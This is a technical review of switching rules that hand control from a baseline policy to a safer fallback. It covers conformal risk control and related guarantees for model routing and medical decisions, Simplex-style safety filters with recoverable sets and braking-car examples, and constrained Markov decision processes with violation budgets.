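If the fallback can fail, raising the threshold can also remove a violation, by returning to the baseline a case that the baseline gets right and the fallback gets wrong. Suppose the fallback fails on case 18 in the example, and the budget rises to 0.20, which allows three violations. Handing over from case 17 onward leaves three violations, starting at case 18 leaves four, and starting at case 19 leaves three again. Algorithm 1 keeps the largest threshold that passes, the score of case 19, even though the next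 lower threshold fails. Such a dip in violations may be due to chance, and searching for the largest passing threshold tends to select dips that are.

Joshi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this situation. By their Theorem 4.2, once n is large enough, the expected risk is at most

ε + C log(n + 1)/(n + 1)

where C depends on the data distribution. The theorem needs more assumptions:

- The cases are independent draws from one distribution, and no two have the same score.
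- The fallback's overall risk is below ε, and the baseline's is above it.
- Among cases with an estimated risk reduction of z, the true reduction averages at least c·z^β, for some constants c > 0 and β ≥ 0.

The last assumption, called a drift condition, is that wherever the model predicts a benefit from handing over, there is one on average, and that this actual benefit doesn't shrink too fast as the predicted benefit approaches zero.

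The proof tracks the violation count as the threshold moves up past each case. Each case changes the count by +1, 0 or −1, and the drift condition makes the count rise on average. The algorithm picks the last point at which the count is within budget. Leaving out one case changes the count by at most one, so it can move that point only across a stretch where the count hardly rises. Because the drift is upward, the longest such stretch has an expected length of order log n. The choice of threshold can therefore affect the new case only if its score lies in a band of about log n cases out of n + 1, and the excess comes from this band.

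This result describes how fast the excess shrinks, but the bound is much too loose to use as a safety margin. The proof's formula for C never goes below 48, so even in the best case the bound allows an excess of 0.08 with 5,000 calibration cases. For the question-answering service with a budget of 0.30, assuming perfect estimates spread evenly between 0 and 0.35, the bound is in the thousands, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. The measured excess was far smaller in the simulated task, where the risk averaged about 0.186 against the budget of 0.18 with cutoffs at which no action was exact-safe.

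A designer who wants a usable bound can fix a short list of thresholds in advance. With m thresholds and n independent cases, a standard argument shows that the expected excess is at most √(log m/(2n)), provided that at least one threshold passes. This bound needs no drift condition, and for 100 thresholds and 5,000 cases it is about 0.02.

Two other 2026 papers deal with losses that can go down as well as up: *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, by Anastasios Angelopoulos, and *Conformal Risk Control Under Non-Monotone Losses*, by Aldirawi, Li and Guo. Joshi and colleagues mention two approaches in this work, finite lists of settings and stability. Angelopoulos uses stability, limiting how much the outcome can change when one case is removed from the data. The threshold proof above adapts one of his bounds. Its own contribution is to show that, for a switching threshold, the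 change is only of order log n.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts the search at the safest setting and stops before the first failure, so every safer setting has passed too. In the example with the failure on case 18, the search would stop at case 17 and never reach the dip at case 19. It is always at least as cautious as the search Angelopoulos uses, and its guarantee needs a generally weaker assumption, which concerns replacing one case instead of removing it. The expected loss is at most the budget plus K times the expected movement of the setting when one case replaces another, where K is the fastest rate at which a single case's loss can change with the setting. A yes-or-no violation has no such K, because it can jump from 0 to 1 right at the threshold. So for the switching rules in this section, the cautious search is a sensible precaution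 but has no proven guarantee.

### What "expected" leaves open

Even the exact guarantee of Theorem 4.4 holds on average over the calibration samples the designer might have drawn. The designer has only one sample, and the rule calibrated on it may exceed the risk budget.

For an exact-safe fallback and independent cases without ties, this risk varies across calibration samples according to a beta distribution with parameters k = ε(n + 1) and n + 1 − k, capped at the baseline's own risk, when k is a whole number. With 19 cases and a budget of 0.15, 44% of calibration samples produce a rule that exceeds the budget, and 11% produce a risk above 0.25 if the baseline's own risk is high enough. With 999 cases, nearly half of the samples still produce a rule that exceeds the budget, but only about one in 20 produces a risk above 0.17.

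Some designers will want more assurance about the one rule they deploy. *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2025), lets the designer choose a second number δ and ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the chosen rule's true risk is at most ε. The method accepts a threshold only if the data would be unlikely for a rule whose risk exceeded ε.

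In the example with the exact-safe fallback and δ = 0.1, a rule with a true risk of 0.15 produces no violations in 19 cases with probability 0.85¹⁹, or about 0.05, and at most one violation with probability 0.20. Only a record with no violations is therefore strong enough evidence against a risk that high, so the system has to hand over from case 8 upward, which makes 12 handovers instead of three. The difference shrinks with more data. Among 999 cases, the stricter test allows about 135 violations, while Algorithm 1 allows 149.

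Learn then Test also works when the fallback can make mistakes, because it tests each threshold separately and doesn't need the loss to be monotone. It must either correct for testing many thresholds or test them in a fixed order and stop at the first failure.

Both kinds of guarantee still average over situations. Prinster and colleagues point out that their guarantee, being an average, suits someone deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population. It is less informative about whether one action is safe for one patient.

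### Tests on X-rays and language models

Joshi and colleagues split the X-ray images at random 20 times, using 70% to train a classifier, 10% to calibrate the baseline, 10% to set the switching threshold and 10% to test the result. The baseline was designed to be cautious. It forms a set of diagnoses that probably contains the right one, then chooses the action whose worst result over that set is least bad. With the cutoff at 4, it still produced violations in 18% of cases, above the budget of 10%. No action is exact-safe at this cutoff. They used random mixing for comparison.

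| Policy | Violation risk | Switch rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.18 | 0 | 1.23 |
| Fallback alone | 0.06 | Not reported | 1.01 |
| Random mixing | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1.07 |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Ten changes of action under Algorithm 1 prevented about nine net violations, compared with fewer than four under random mixing. The average loss was also lower than with either policy alone, presumably because the algorithm replaced the baseline's worst choices but kept the baseline's action for patients for whom the fallback was too cautious.

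How much the score helps depends on the task. With the cutoff at 2, the switch rates were much closer, at 16% and 19%. A second version of the baseline, with a less demanding standard for its set of diagnoses, had a risk of 11% at the cutoff of 4, so it needed little correction. Algorithm 1 changed the action for 1% of its patients, and random mixing changed it for 5%.

Joshi and colleagues tested the question-answering service on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Qwen3-4B (four billion parameters) as the small model and Qwen3-32B as the large one. They fitted the score on 5,000 questions, set the threshold on another 5,000 and tested on the remaining 2,032, and repeated this 20 times. The score came from two logistic regressions (simple models for yes-or-no outcomes), one for each model's errors. Each regression took as input the internal states of both models halfway through their layers. Compute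 is measured in teraFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) per question.

| Budget | Switch rate, Algorithm 1 | Switch rate, random mixing | Compute, Algorithm 1 | Compute, random mixing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 91% | 138 | 158 | 12% |
| 0.30 | 48% | 63% | 93 | 115 | 19% |
| 0.35 | 25% | 36% | 57 | 69 | 18% |

With a smaller baseline of 1.7 billion parameters, the saving ranged from 6% at a budget of 0.25 to 23% at 0.50. A small saving is expected at 0.25 because that budget is just above the large model's error rate, so nearly every question must go to that model, whatever the score.

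The error rate matched the budget to two decimal places in every row of the table, but this is an empirical result. Joshi and colleagues say they did not verify the assumptions of Theorem 4.2 for these models. One assumption fails if the regressions ever predict that the large model will do worse than the small one, because the score sets all such differences to zero, which creates ties.

The compute figures also make the method look slightly more efficient than it is, because they include only the model that answers. Calculating the score requires the large model's internal state, so every question has to go at least halfway through the large model, even if the small one answers. For a question of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), that would add about 6 teraFLOPs, compared with a saving of 22 at the middle budget. Random mixing doesn't require this extra computation.

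The rule could probably also save more compute, because it ranks questions by risk reduction rather than by risk reduction per unit of compute. At a budget of 0.35, it made about 31% fewer handovers than random mixing but saved only 18% of the compute. The compute used by the small model explains part of the difference. The rest suggests that the questions the rule handed over took the large model longer than average. Ranking by the ratio should save more, but the system would then have to predict how long the large model will reason.

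### When only one action's outcome is known

Algorithm 1 requires data on whether each policy's action would have been a violation in every calibration case. With an exact-safe fallback, the baseline's outcomes are enough. In the X-ray task, the diagnosis determines this for all four actions, and on a benchmark it is easy to run both models on every question. But a doctor choosing a drug for a patient, or a laboratory choosing a molecule to make, sees only the outcome of the option chosen.

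Prinster and colleagues need data only from the safe policy. They start with a new policy that someone has optimised for performance and an older one whose risk is known to be within the budget. The new policy plays the part of the baseline and the older one the part of the fallback. Instead of switching between them, the method limits how much more often the agent may take an action than the safe policy does:

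π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π_new(a | x), β·π_safe(a | x))

The sign ∝ means that the values are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the safe policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the new policy takes them with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. With β = 2, the minimums are 0.20, 0.18 and 0.02, which rescale to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. So the agent takes C, the new policy's most likely action, only one time in 20. Any β below about 0.22 reproduces the safe policy, and any β of 50 or more reproduces the new one.

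To choose β, the method reweights the safe policy's record. If the capped policy would take an action five times as often as the safe policy did, each recorded case with that action counts five times as much. The method raises β step by step and stops before the first value that fails the test

w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ + w_max·B ≤ ε

where ℓᵢ is the loss in case i, B is the largest possible loss, w_max is a cautious estimate of the new case's weight, and the weights add up to 1. When the weights are equal and B = 1, the left side is the same (violations + 1)/(n + 1) as in Algorithm 1. With a larger β the weights become more uneven, so the allowance for the new case grows and the test gets harder to pass.

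This guarantee also has a stability term. The expected loss is at most ε + max(ε, B − ε)·s, where s is the expected relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. If ε = 0.1, B = 1 and replacing a case changes β by 2% on average, the limit is 0.118. The cap makes the agent's behaviour change smoothly with β, so this guarantee, unlike the one with K above, doesn't require each case's loss to change smoothly. It also assumes a stable mix of situations and exact weights. Exact weights require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

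Prinster and colleagues tested the cap on two kinds of search. In the first, a program chose which data points to learn from, and some choices were infeasible. The cap kept the share of infeasible choices to the 20% budget on three datasets, and in some cases the program also learned to predict better than it did without a cap. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulation of molecular design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Budgets above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the search wasted fewer attempts. Even a 60% budget is very lax compared with the other examples here, so this is evidence that a loose cap can improve results, but not that a strict cap would avoid making them worse.

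A separate experiment applied the cautious search to medical answers from a language model. The search set the confidence below which a system drops a claim, to limit the share of false claims among those that remain. This share can rise or fall as the filter gets stricter. The search met the target at every level tested and retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test.

The cap needs no model of risk, but it is less precise than a threshold on risk reduction because it restricts a harmless new action as much as a dangerous one if the safe policy rarely took either. A designer with a good risk model and outcomes for both policies will usually do better with Algorithm 1. The cap is more useful when all the data come from the safe policy.

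Sometimes the constraint depends on an outcome that nobody observes. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) consider a trial that treats patients one after another while searching for the best treatment. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose what to try next. The constraint is violated when a patient's outcome is worse than it would have been under the standard of care by more than a tolerance ω.

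Their method predicts the outcome under standard care and adds a margin based on the prediction errors in calibration data. The true outcome lies below the resulting upper bound with probability at least 1 − m. For m = 0.01 with equally weighted data, this guarantee requires at least 99 calibration patients, for the same reason that Algorithm 1 needs 999 cases for a budget of 0.001. The method records a violation whenever the new treatment's outcome plus ω is below the bound.

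Recorded violations widen the model's uncertainty intervals, and steps without violations narrow them. As the intervals widen, fewer treatments look safe. When no new treatment looks safe, the trial returns to standard care, which meets the constraint by definition.

Because the bound can fail, the target for recorded violations has to be below the budget. Avery and colleagues set it at (ε − m)/(1 − m), or about 0.091 for ε = 0.1 and m = 0.01. This formula assumes that failures of the bound are independent of recorded violations. They may not be, because a bound that is too low also makes violations harder to notice. A target of ε − m, or 0.09 here, avoids the assumption and is only slightly stricter.

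Short runs need a much larger correction. At the update rate the researchers used, the feedback can overshoot by about six violations, so a 100-step run that starts with no adjustment needs a working target of about 0.031 to meet a target of 0.091. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration patients are exchangeable with those in the trial, if necessary after reweighting to account for differences such as older patients at the trial hospital.

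Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator, where the goal was a higher yield, and on film ratings, where the goal was to recommend less popular films without disappointing viewers. They ran each test ten times with a violation budget of 0.1. Recorded violations stayed below the budget, and only a few of them were real. Without a safety constraint, the search far exceeded the budget. A version given the true outcome under standard care came closer to using the whole budget because it needed no margin.

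Raising the tolerance ω led to fewer returns to standard care and better final results. In simulations with noisier data or a worse predictor of the outcome under standard care, violations stayed within the budget, but the method returned to standard care more often. Comparing against several standards of care at once quickly becomes impractical. For example, with a budget of 0.05 and four estimated outcomes, each with a 1% chance that its bound fails, the target for recorded violations drops to about 0.01.

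## Switching while the fallback can still prevent the violation

When decisions are separate, the fallback works as well on the next case as on this one. But when a car is moving towards an obstacle, brakes that would have stopped it in time from 50 metres away can't do so from 20. The switching rule for such a system has to act while the fallback can still prevent the violation. This section considers only constraints that allow no violations, since those that tolerate some risk over a run call for other methods.

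The standard design is Sha's Simplex architecture, in which a decision module chooses between the baseline and the fallback at every control step. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built one for a small wheeled robot that follows a path. The baseline is a neural network trained by imitation, and the fallback is a conventional path-following controller. The decision module switches to the fallback when continuing with the baseline would be unsafe, and switches back once the robot has recovered. Engineers have to verify the fallback and the decision module, but not the baseline. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback needs only a simple, verified way to maintain or restore safety, even if it can't do the baseline's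 job.

### Why it isn't enough to look ahead for danger

An obvious rule for the decision module is to predict what the baseline will do next and hand over if the prediction includes a violation. Miller and colleagues show how this fails in a system with a starting state q₀, a second state q₁, and a violation:

| Current state | Next state under the fallback | Next state under the baseline |
|---|---|---|
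| q₀ | q₀ | q₁ |
| q₁ | Violation | Violation |

In q₀, the rule predicts that the baseline will lead to q₁. Since q₁ is not itself a violation, the baseline keeps control. In q₁, the rule predicts a violation and switches to the fallback, but the fallback now causes a violation too. Looking two steps ahead would solve this case. But any fixed lookahead will be too short if there are enough states between q₁ and the violation where the fallback can no longer prevent it.

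The decision module should instead check whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from the next state onward. To make this precise, let B be the set of unsafe states, and let D(q, a) be the state that follows q when controller a acts. A set R of states is *recoverable* if it meets two conditions:

1. R contains no unsafe state, so R ∩ B = ∅.
2. One step under the fallback never leaves R, so D(q, fallback) ∈ R for every q in R.

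The union of two recoverable sets is also recoverable, so there is a largest recoverable set. It contains every state from which the fallback keeps the system safe forever. The switching rule is to use the baseline in state q if D(q, baseline) ∈ R, and the fallback otherwise.

A short induction proves that this rule is safe. Suppose the system starts in R and is still in R at some later step. If the rule selects the baseline, the next state is in R, because that is the condition for selecting it. If the rule selects the fallback, the next state is in R by the second condition. So the system is in R at every step, and R contains no unsafe states. In the example, R contains only q₀. The baseline would take the system out of R, so the rule keeps selecting the fallback.

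The proof holds whatever the baseline does after the next step, so it covers a baseline that is badly designed or even malicious. It requires that the system starts in R and that the decision module predicts one step correctly. If several next states are possible, all of them have to be in R.

### A braking car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. The recoverable set therefore contains every combination of speed and distance to the obstacle where the distance is at least v²/(2b).

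The car has to switch before it is 40 metres from the obstacle, because a handover takes time. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, and the baseline may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² until they do. The car could then travel 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 6.1 metres and reach 20.6 m/s before it starts braking. Stopping from 20.6 m/s takes another 42.4 metres, so the car has to switch about 48.5 metres from the obstacle.

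A rule that looks only one second ahead for a collision would switch too late. The accelerating car covers 21 metres in a second, so the rule doesn't switch until the obstacle is about 21 metres away. After the delay, the car has 14.9 metres left in which to brake, and it hits the obstacle at 16.6 m/s, or about 60 km/h. A lookahead of 2.2 seconds would have been just long enough. At 30 m/s, however, the switch has to come at 103 metres, which takes a lookahead of 3.1 seconds. A designer who wants a fixed lookahead must therefore choose it for the highest speed, which makes the rule too cautious at lower speeds.

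The distance is also sensitive to the model. If the decision module checks the state only every 0.1 seconds, and the 0.3 seconds cover only the response of the brakes, up to 0.4 seconds can pass before the car starts to brake, and the distance rises to 51.4 metres. If instead ice halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the distance rises to 91 metres, and a rule designed for a dry road will switch more than 40 metres too late.

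### When the safe rule is too strict

In their second example, Miller and colleagues change one entry in the table. The baseline now takes the system from q₁ back to q₀, while the fallback still causes a violation from q₁. A system that always uses the baseline alternates between q₀ and q₁ without a violation. With a reward of 1 for each step under the baseline and a discount factor of γ, it earns 1/(1 − γ) in total. The only non-empty recoverable set is still {q₀}, so the rule from the proof never lets the baseline act and earns nothing.

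Overtaking a lorry on a two-lane road is an example. Halfway past the lorry, a car can safely finish the manoeuvre, but it would be dangerous to switch to a fallback that brakes in its lane.

Whether the rule is over-cautious here depends on how far the designer trusts the baseline, because in q₁ only the baseline can prevent a violation. Avoiding states like q₁ is reasonable if the fallback exists because nobody has verified the baseline, but unnecessarily restrictive if the designer has a reliable model of what the baseline does. The optimal rules that Miller and colleagues look for require such a model, or enough experience of the baseline to replace one.

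### Testing the handover by simulation

The recoverable set is harder to write down for a complicated vehicle than for the braking car. The decision module can avoid writing it down by simulating a handover to the fallback from the current state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that do this. All three need a *terminal region*, a set of safe states in which the fallback is known to keep the system forever. For the car, this could be all the states in which it has stopped short of the obstacle.

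The first method, *model predictive shielding*, simulates the baseline for one update interval and then the fallback. If the simulated path is safe throughout and ends in the terminal region, the baseline keeps control until the next update. Otherwise the fallback takes over. For a car whose brakes respond instantly and whose decision module updates every 0.3 seconds, this test amounts to the 48.5-metre calculation above. The method is over-cautious when a handover would fail at the next update but succeed later, as in the example where the baseline returns from q₁ to q₀.

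The second method, *gatekeeper*, tries a range of handover times up to some horizon and picks the latest one that passes the same test. The baseline may keep control until that time, and new searches along the way can push the handover later. In the example, gatekeeper finds that two steps of the baseline lead back to q₀, where the fallback is safe, so it lets the baseline act. It can still switch earlier than necessary if the horizon is too short or the handover times it tries are too far apart. With a later handover, the safety argument relies on predicting the baseline correctly for several seconds instead of one update.

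The third method uses a *backup control barrier function*. It doesn't hand over at all, but adjusts the baseline's command as little as it can while keeping a handover possible. Let h be the smallest safety margin along the simulated path of the fallback, including the margin for ending in the terminal region. The method requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it has to stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

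For the car at distance d from the obstacle, h = d − v²/(2b). At 60 metres and 20 m/s, the margin is 20 metres. If the car accelerates at a, the margin shrinks by v + va/b = 20 + 4a metres per second. With α(h) = h per second, it may shrink by at most 20 metres per second, so the car may not accelerate at all, even though a handover isn't due until 48.5 metres. At 50 metres and the same speed, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. With a steeper α, the method would intervene later. The method is therefore over-cautious when the margin is large but shrinking fast. It is also over-cautious when the baseline is safe but the fallback isn't, because h depends only on the fallback's path.

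Kim and colleagues prove that, whenever it runs a new search, gatekeeper leaves the baseline in control in every state where model predictive shielding does. The same holds for the states where the barrier method leaves the baseline in control, except possibly at the edge of that region. They then compare the methods in two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot has to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly comes through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback is to hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car has a clear lane ahead, but its fallback is to cross a lane with a moving vehicle in it to reach an empty one.

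| Method | Baseline left unchanged, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Baseline left unchanged, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the first two methods sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never arrived. With gatekeeper, the robot retreated once, let the obstacle pass, and left as soon as a later handover was possible. On the highway, the first two methods made the car change lanes when it could have continued straight. In the hallway, the search took longer than the single test (10.9 milliseconds against 1.3), but testing all the handover times in parallel removed the difference. These are averages over only five trials per task, chosen to show the effect of a later handover, so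 the size of the advantage could be quite different elsewhere.

### A fielded system

The F-16 fighter has an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began deploying in 2014. The pilot is the baseline, and the fallback is an escape manoeuvre in which the aircraft levels its wings and then pulls up hard. The system continually predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

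This is close to the test in model predictive shielding, since the system checks whether the escape would still work. Low altitude alone doesn't trigger the escape, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would have good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system needs no response from the pilot, so it also works when the pilot has lost consciousness in a tight turn.

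### Enlarging the recoverable set

A poor fallback makes all of these rules over-cautious, because it can take over from fewer states. They are also over-cautious if the designer's estimate of the recoverable set is too small, and unsafe if it is too large.

Jäger and colleagues describe two usual ways to estimate which states a fallback can recover from. Engineers can calculate a simple shape in advance, such as an ellipsoid, which is quick to check but leaves out many recoverable states. Or the system can calculate, while running, where it might end up, which is more accurate but may not finish before the next control step. Their method does most of the calculation in advance for separate ranges of conditions, such as how sharply the path bends, and combines the results that apply at the time. It can also choose between several fallback controllers that recover from different states. On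 their robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, which was less than a tenth of the control period.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) certifies a tube around a reference path. Inside the tube, the fallback shrinks the system's distance from the reference at a steady percentage rate, k, so switching to it from anywhere in the tube is safe. The method also gives a margin for errors in the model. If the tube has radius r, a disturbance can't push the system out if its outward push is at most kr. For example, with k = 0.5 per second and r = 2 metres, the fallback can withstand an outward push of up to 1 metre per second. A steady push of 0.4 metres per second would leave the system within 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 metres of the reference in the long run.

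In a test on a two-dimensional system for which the exact answer is known, the tube covered 83% of the states from which some controller could keep the system safe. The tube was 32% larger than the set from a backup control barrier function with a prediction horizon of 1.25 time units, but the two were the same size when that horizon was 2.29.

The method also sets the switching time. In this example it switched at time 0.70, although a switch was safe until 1.71. It switched early because the objective rewards an easy recovery as well as requiring a safe one. A designer who wants to use the baseline as much as possible would need a different objective. Berrueta and colleagues also report that the method repeatedly brought a full-size racecar back from an aggressive line in the rain. The car's computer was too slow for the exact calculations, so it used approximations. Those runs therefore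 lack the full guarantee, but they are evidence that the approximations work.

### Fallbacks checked only for a few seconds

Sometimes the designer has no terminal region. When a robot moves among people, a place where it could stop safely now may not be safe in a minute. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim and colleagues only require a fallback to stay safe over a short simulation, so one that passes a three-second simulation has a guarantee for only three seconds. A backup policy, as they use the term, reaches a terminal region and can remain there, so its guarantee lasts as long as the model and the constraints stay the same.

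Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s with an obstacle 39 metres ahead. Under full braking, it travels 37.5 metres in three seconds, so it passes the three-second test without a collision. But it is still moving at 5 m/s, and it hits the obstacle a moment later. The first example from Miller and colleagues has the same problem, except that here the short lookahead applies to the fallback. The car would have failed the test if it had been required to be at rest when the simulation ended.

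Kim and colleagues compensate for the weaker guarantee with a larger choice of manoeuvres. Their method simulates a library of fallbacks in parallel, such as stopping, turning left and turning right. For each fallback that stays safe, it computes which commands would satisfy that fallback's safety condition. It picks the fallback that leaves the widest range of commands and applies the command in that range closest to the baseline's.

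The library method was tested in simulations where conditions change during the run, so that a backup that was valid at the start stops being valid. In one, a hospital robot meets stretchers that fill the corridor and move faster than it can. The library method succeeded in 86% of 100 cases, usually by steering the robot into a side room until the stretchers had passed. When the only fallback was to retrace the route, gatekeeper succeeded in 14% and model predictive shielding in 4%. In another simulation, a car reaches a patch of black ice near other obstacles. The library method had no failures in 100 trials, while gatekeeper failed in 76–82% and model predictive shielding in 73–80%, depending on the fallback. Gatekeeper's search for later handover times therefore brought no benefit when the prediction of the road was wrong.

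Part of the advantage comes from having more manoeuvres to choose from, but how the method chooses also matters. When the hospital robot used the same library but picked the fallback that changed the baseline's command least, it succeeded in only 1% of cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that this version kept the robot on its route until it no longer had time or space to get out of the way. A rule that makes each intervention as small as possible can leave the robot with no safe options. Even the better version collided or ran out of permitted commands in 12% of the hospital cases, so it doesn't meet a constraint of no violations.

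### Finding the best rule with a single reward

The recoverable-set rule is safe but can be far from optimal. Miller and colleagues look for the best safe rule by turning the constraint into part of the reward. All ordinary rewards have to be zero or positive. Let r_max be the largest reward for any step, γ the discount factor, and n the number of states. In every unsafe state, they replace the reward with a penalty of

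r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

They then look for the rule with the highest total reward, without any separate constraint. For a system in which each action has one definite result, they prove the following:

1. Some best rule depends only on the current state and doesn't choose at random.
2. A safe rule exists exactly when the best total reward is zero or more.
3. If a safe rule exists, a best rule of this kind for the new reward is also the best safe rule for the original reward.

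The main step in the proof shows that an unsafe rule always has a negative total. A rule that depends only on the current state repeats itself once it returns to a state it has already visited, so if it ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so at some step k before step n. The discounted penalty is then γᵏ × r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ)). Because k is less than n, this is more than r_max/(1 − γ), the most any run could earn even with the maximum reward at every step. The penalty therefore exceeds the rewards and makes the total negative, while a safe run always has a total of zero or more.

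The penalty is manageable for small n. With γ = 0.995 and n = 400, it is about 1,485 times r_max. With n = 10,000, it is about 10²⁴ times r_max, so large that a computer adding it to ordinary rewards will lose the rewards in rounding. Real systems can have far more states. A vehicle described by four quantities, each divided into 100 values, has 100 million states, and the penalty then has more than 200,000 digits.

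Random outcomes make the penalty larger still, because an unsafe rule might reach a violation only rarely. Miller and colleagues therefore also divide by the probability of the least likely n-step path. If some transitions have a probability of 0.01 and n is 400, that probability could be as low as 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, making the penalty far too large for standard computer arithmetic to represent.

### What the trained networks achieved

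In their 2023 experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced the number of states with the length of a training run, 150 steps for cruise control and 400 for the other tasks. The same argument then covers only violations within a run of that length. They used an ordinary learning algorithm to train small neural networks to choose between the two controllers, with the same reward for using the baseline as before.

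In each of the five simulated tasks, one or more vehicles follow a leader and must not get too close. The comparison rule used reachability analysis to calculate a set containing every state that the baseline could reach within the lookahead. In cruise control, this rule switched to the fallback if any part of that set lay outside the recoverable set. In the other tasks, the recoverable set was too hard to compute, so the rule only checked for violations within the lookahead, which does not guarantee safety. The table shows how often each rule used the baseline, first from the starting conditions used in training and then over 100 randomised trials.

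| Task | Learned rule, training start | Reachability rule, training start | Learned rule, 100 trials | Reachability rule, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 54% | 12% | 65% | 20% |
| Following a turning vehicle | 53% | 36% | 57% | 7% |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft among buildings | 89% | 65% | 89% | 48% |
| Four followers | 47% | 54% | 47% | 54% |

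The learned rule was also much faster in the larger tasks. With four followers, it took 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 876 for the reachability calculation.

The theorem describes the exact optimum and doesn't guarantee that a network will reach it after a few million training steps. In the obstacle task, neither rule caused a violation in the 100 trials, but the reachability rule used the baseline far more often than the learned rule did. A network that had found the best safe rule shouldn't have used the baseline so much less. Miller and colleagues conclude that training produced a safe rule there, but not an optimal one.

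The safety of the networks doesn't follow from the theorem either. Miller and colleagues evaluated each network after every round of training and kept the best performer among those that had been safe in the evaluation. The evidence for safety is therefore the test record, and 100 runs without a violation show only, at 95% confidence, that the risk of a violation is at most about 3% per run. If no violations are allowed, a learned rule like this must be combined with something that guarantees safety, such as a check against the recoverable set. The comparison also covers only simple lookahead rules and leaves out gatekeeper, which first appeared in the same year and addresses the same kind of over-caution.

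### When the system also has to reach a goal

In these models, a best safe rule always exists if any safe rule does. This is not guaranteed when the system must also reach a goal. Miller and colleagues give an example with a starting state q₀, a goal state, and a reward state that gives a reward of 1 per visit. From q₀, the fallback leads to the goal and the baseline leads to the reward state. Both controllers lead back to q₀ from either of those states. The system must visit the goal at least once and should collect as much reward as possible.

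If the system used only the baseline, it would collect a reward at every second step, for a total of γ/(1 − γ²). (The paper gives 1/(1 − γ), which is the total for a reward at every step, but the argument works either way.) To visit the goal, the system must give up one of these rewards. If it does so after 2k steps, it loses γ²ᵏ⁺¹. With γ = 0.995, the total without the visit is 99.75. Going to the goal at once loses 0.995, and waiting for 400 steps reduces the loss to about 0.13. Waiting longer always reduces the loss further, but a system that waits forever never reaches the goal, so there is no best rule for the designer to choose.

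The designer can get arbitrarily close to the upper limit with a rule that counts steps, or with one that chooses the fallback in q₀ with a small fixed probability. A rule that uses only the current state and no randomness always picks the same controller in q₀, so it either earns nothing or never reaches the goal. Miller and colleagues leave open how to construct near-optimal rules automatically for larger systems. A deadline for reaching the goal would avoid the difficulty, because there would be a last possible moment to head for it.

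*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) deals with learned controllers for robots that weigh several tonnes, and aims to guarantee that the robot reaches its goal rather than to maximize reward. An action by the learned controller can set the robot back before the fallback takes over, and if this happens repeatedly, the robot can stay safe without making progress. The method tracks these setbacks with a function that measures how much of the task remains. If every period under either controller ends, the robot reaches its goal after a finite number of switches.

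## Spending a violation budget over many steps

Some systems can tolerate an occasional violation. The designer of a delivery robot might accept three scraped kerbs in every hundred trips, and must then decide where in a trip to take that risk. Switching to the fallback early in a trip saves part of the violation budget for later steps, where the baseline may gain more from it. The switching rule therefore has to account for the whole run.

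The problem is a constrained Markov decision process with two actions, using the baseline or using the fallback. Action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a) and carries a probability c(s, a) of a violation. For runs of a fixed length, the designer wants the switching rule that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[number of violations] ≤ ε

### A price on violations

As with separate decisions, the solution starts by putting a price λ on each violation. For a given λ, the agent maximises its total reward minus λ times the number of violations, with no other constraint. This is an ordinary decision problem, which a program can solve by working backwards from the last step. If V(s) is the best priced total from state s onward, and s′ is the next state, then

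V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + E[V(s′)] }

It helps to separate the two parts of this total. Let R(s, a) be the expected reward from now until the end of the run if the agent chooses a now and follows the best switching rule for λ afterwards. Let C(s, a) be the expected number of violations over the same period. The agent should hand over when

λ × [C(s, baseline) − C(s, fallback)] > R(s, baseline) − R(s, fallback)

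The left side is the value of the violations the handover prevents, and the right side is the reward it gives up. The best rule for separate decisions with varying costs had the same form, but here both sides include everything that happens later in the run.

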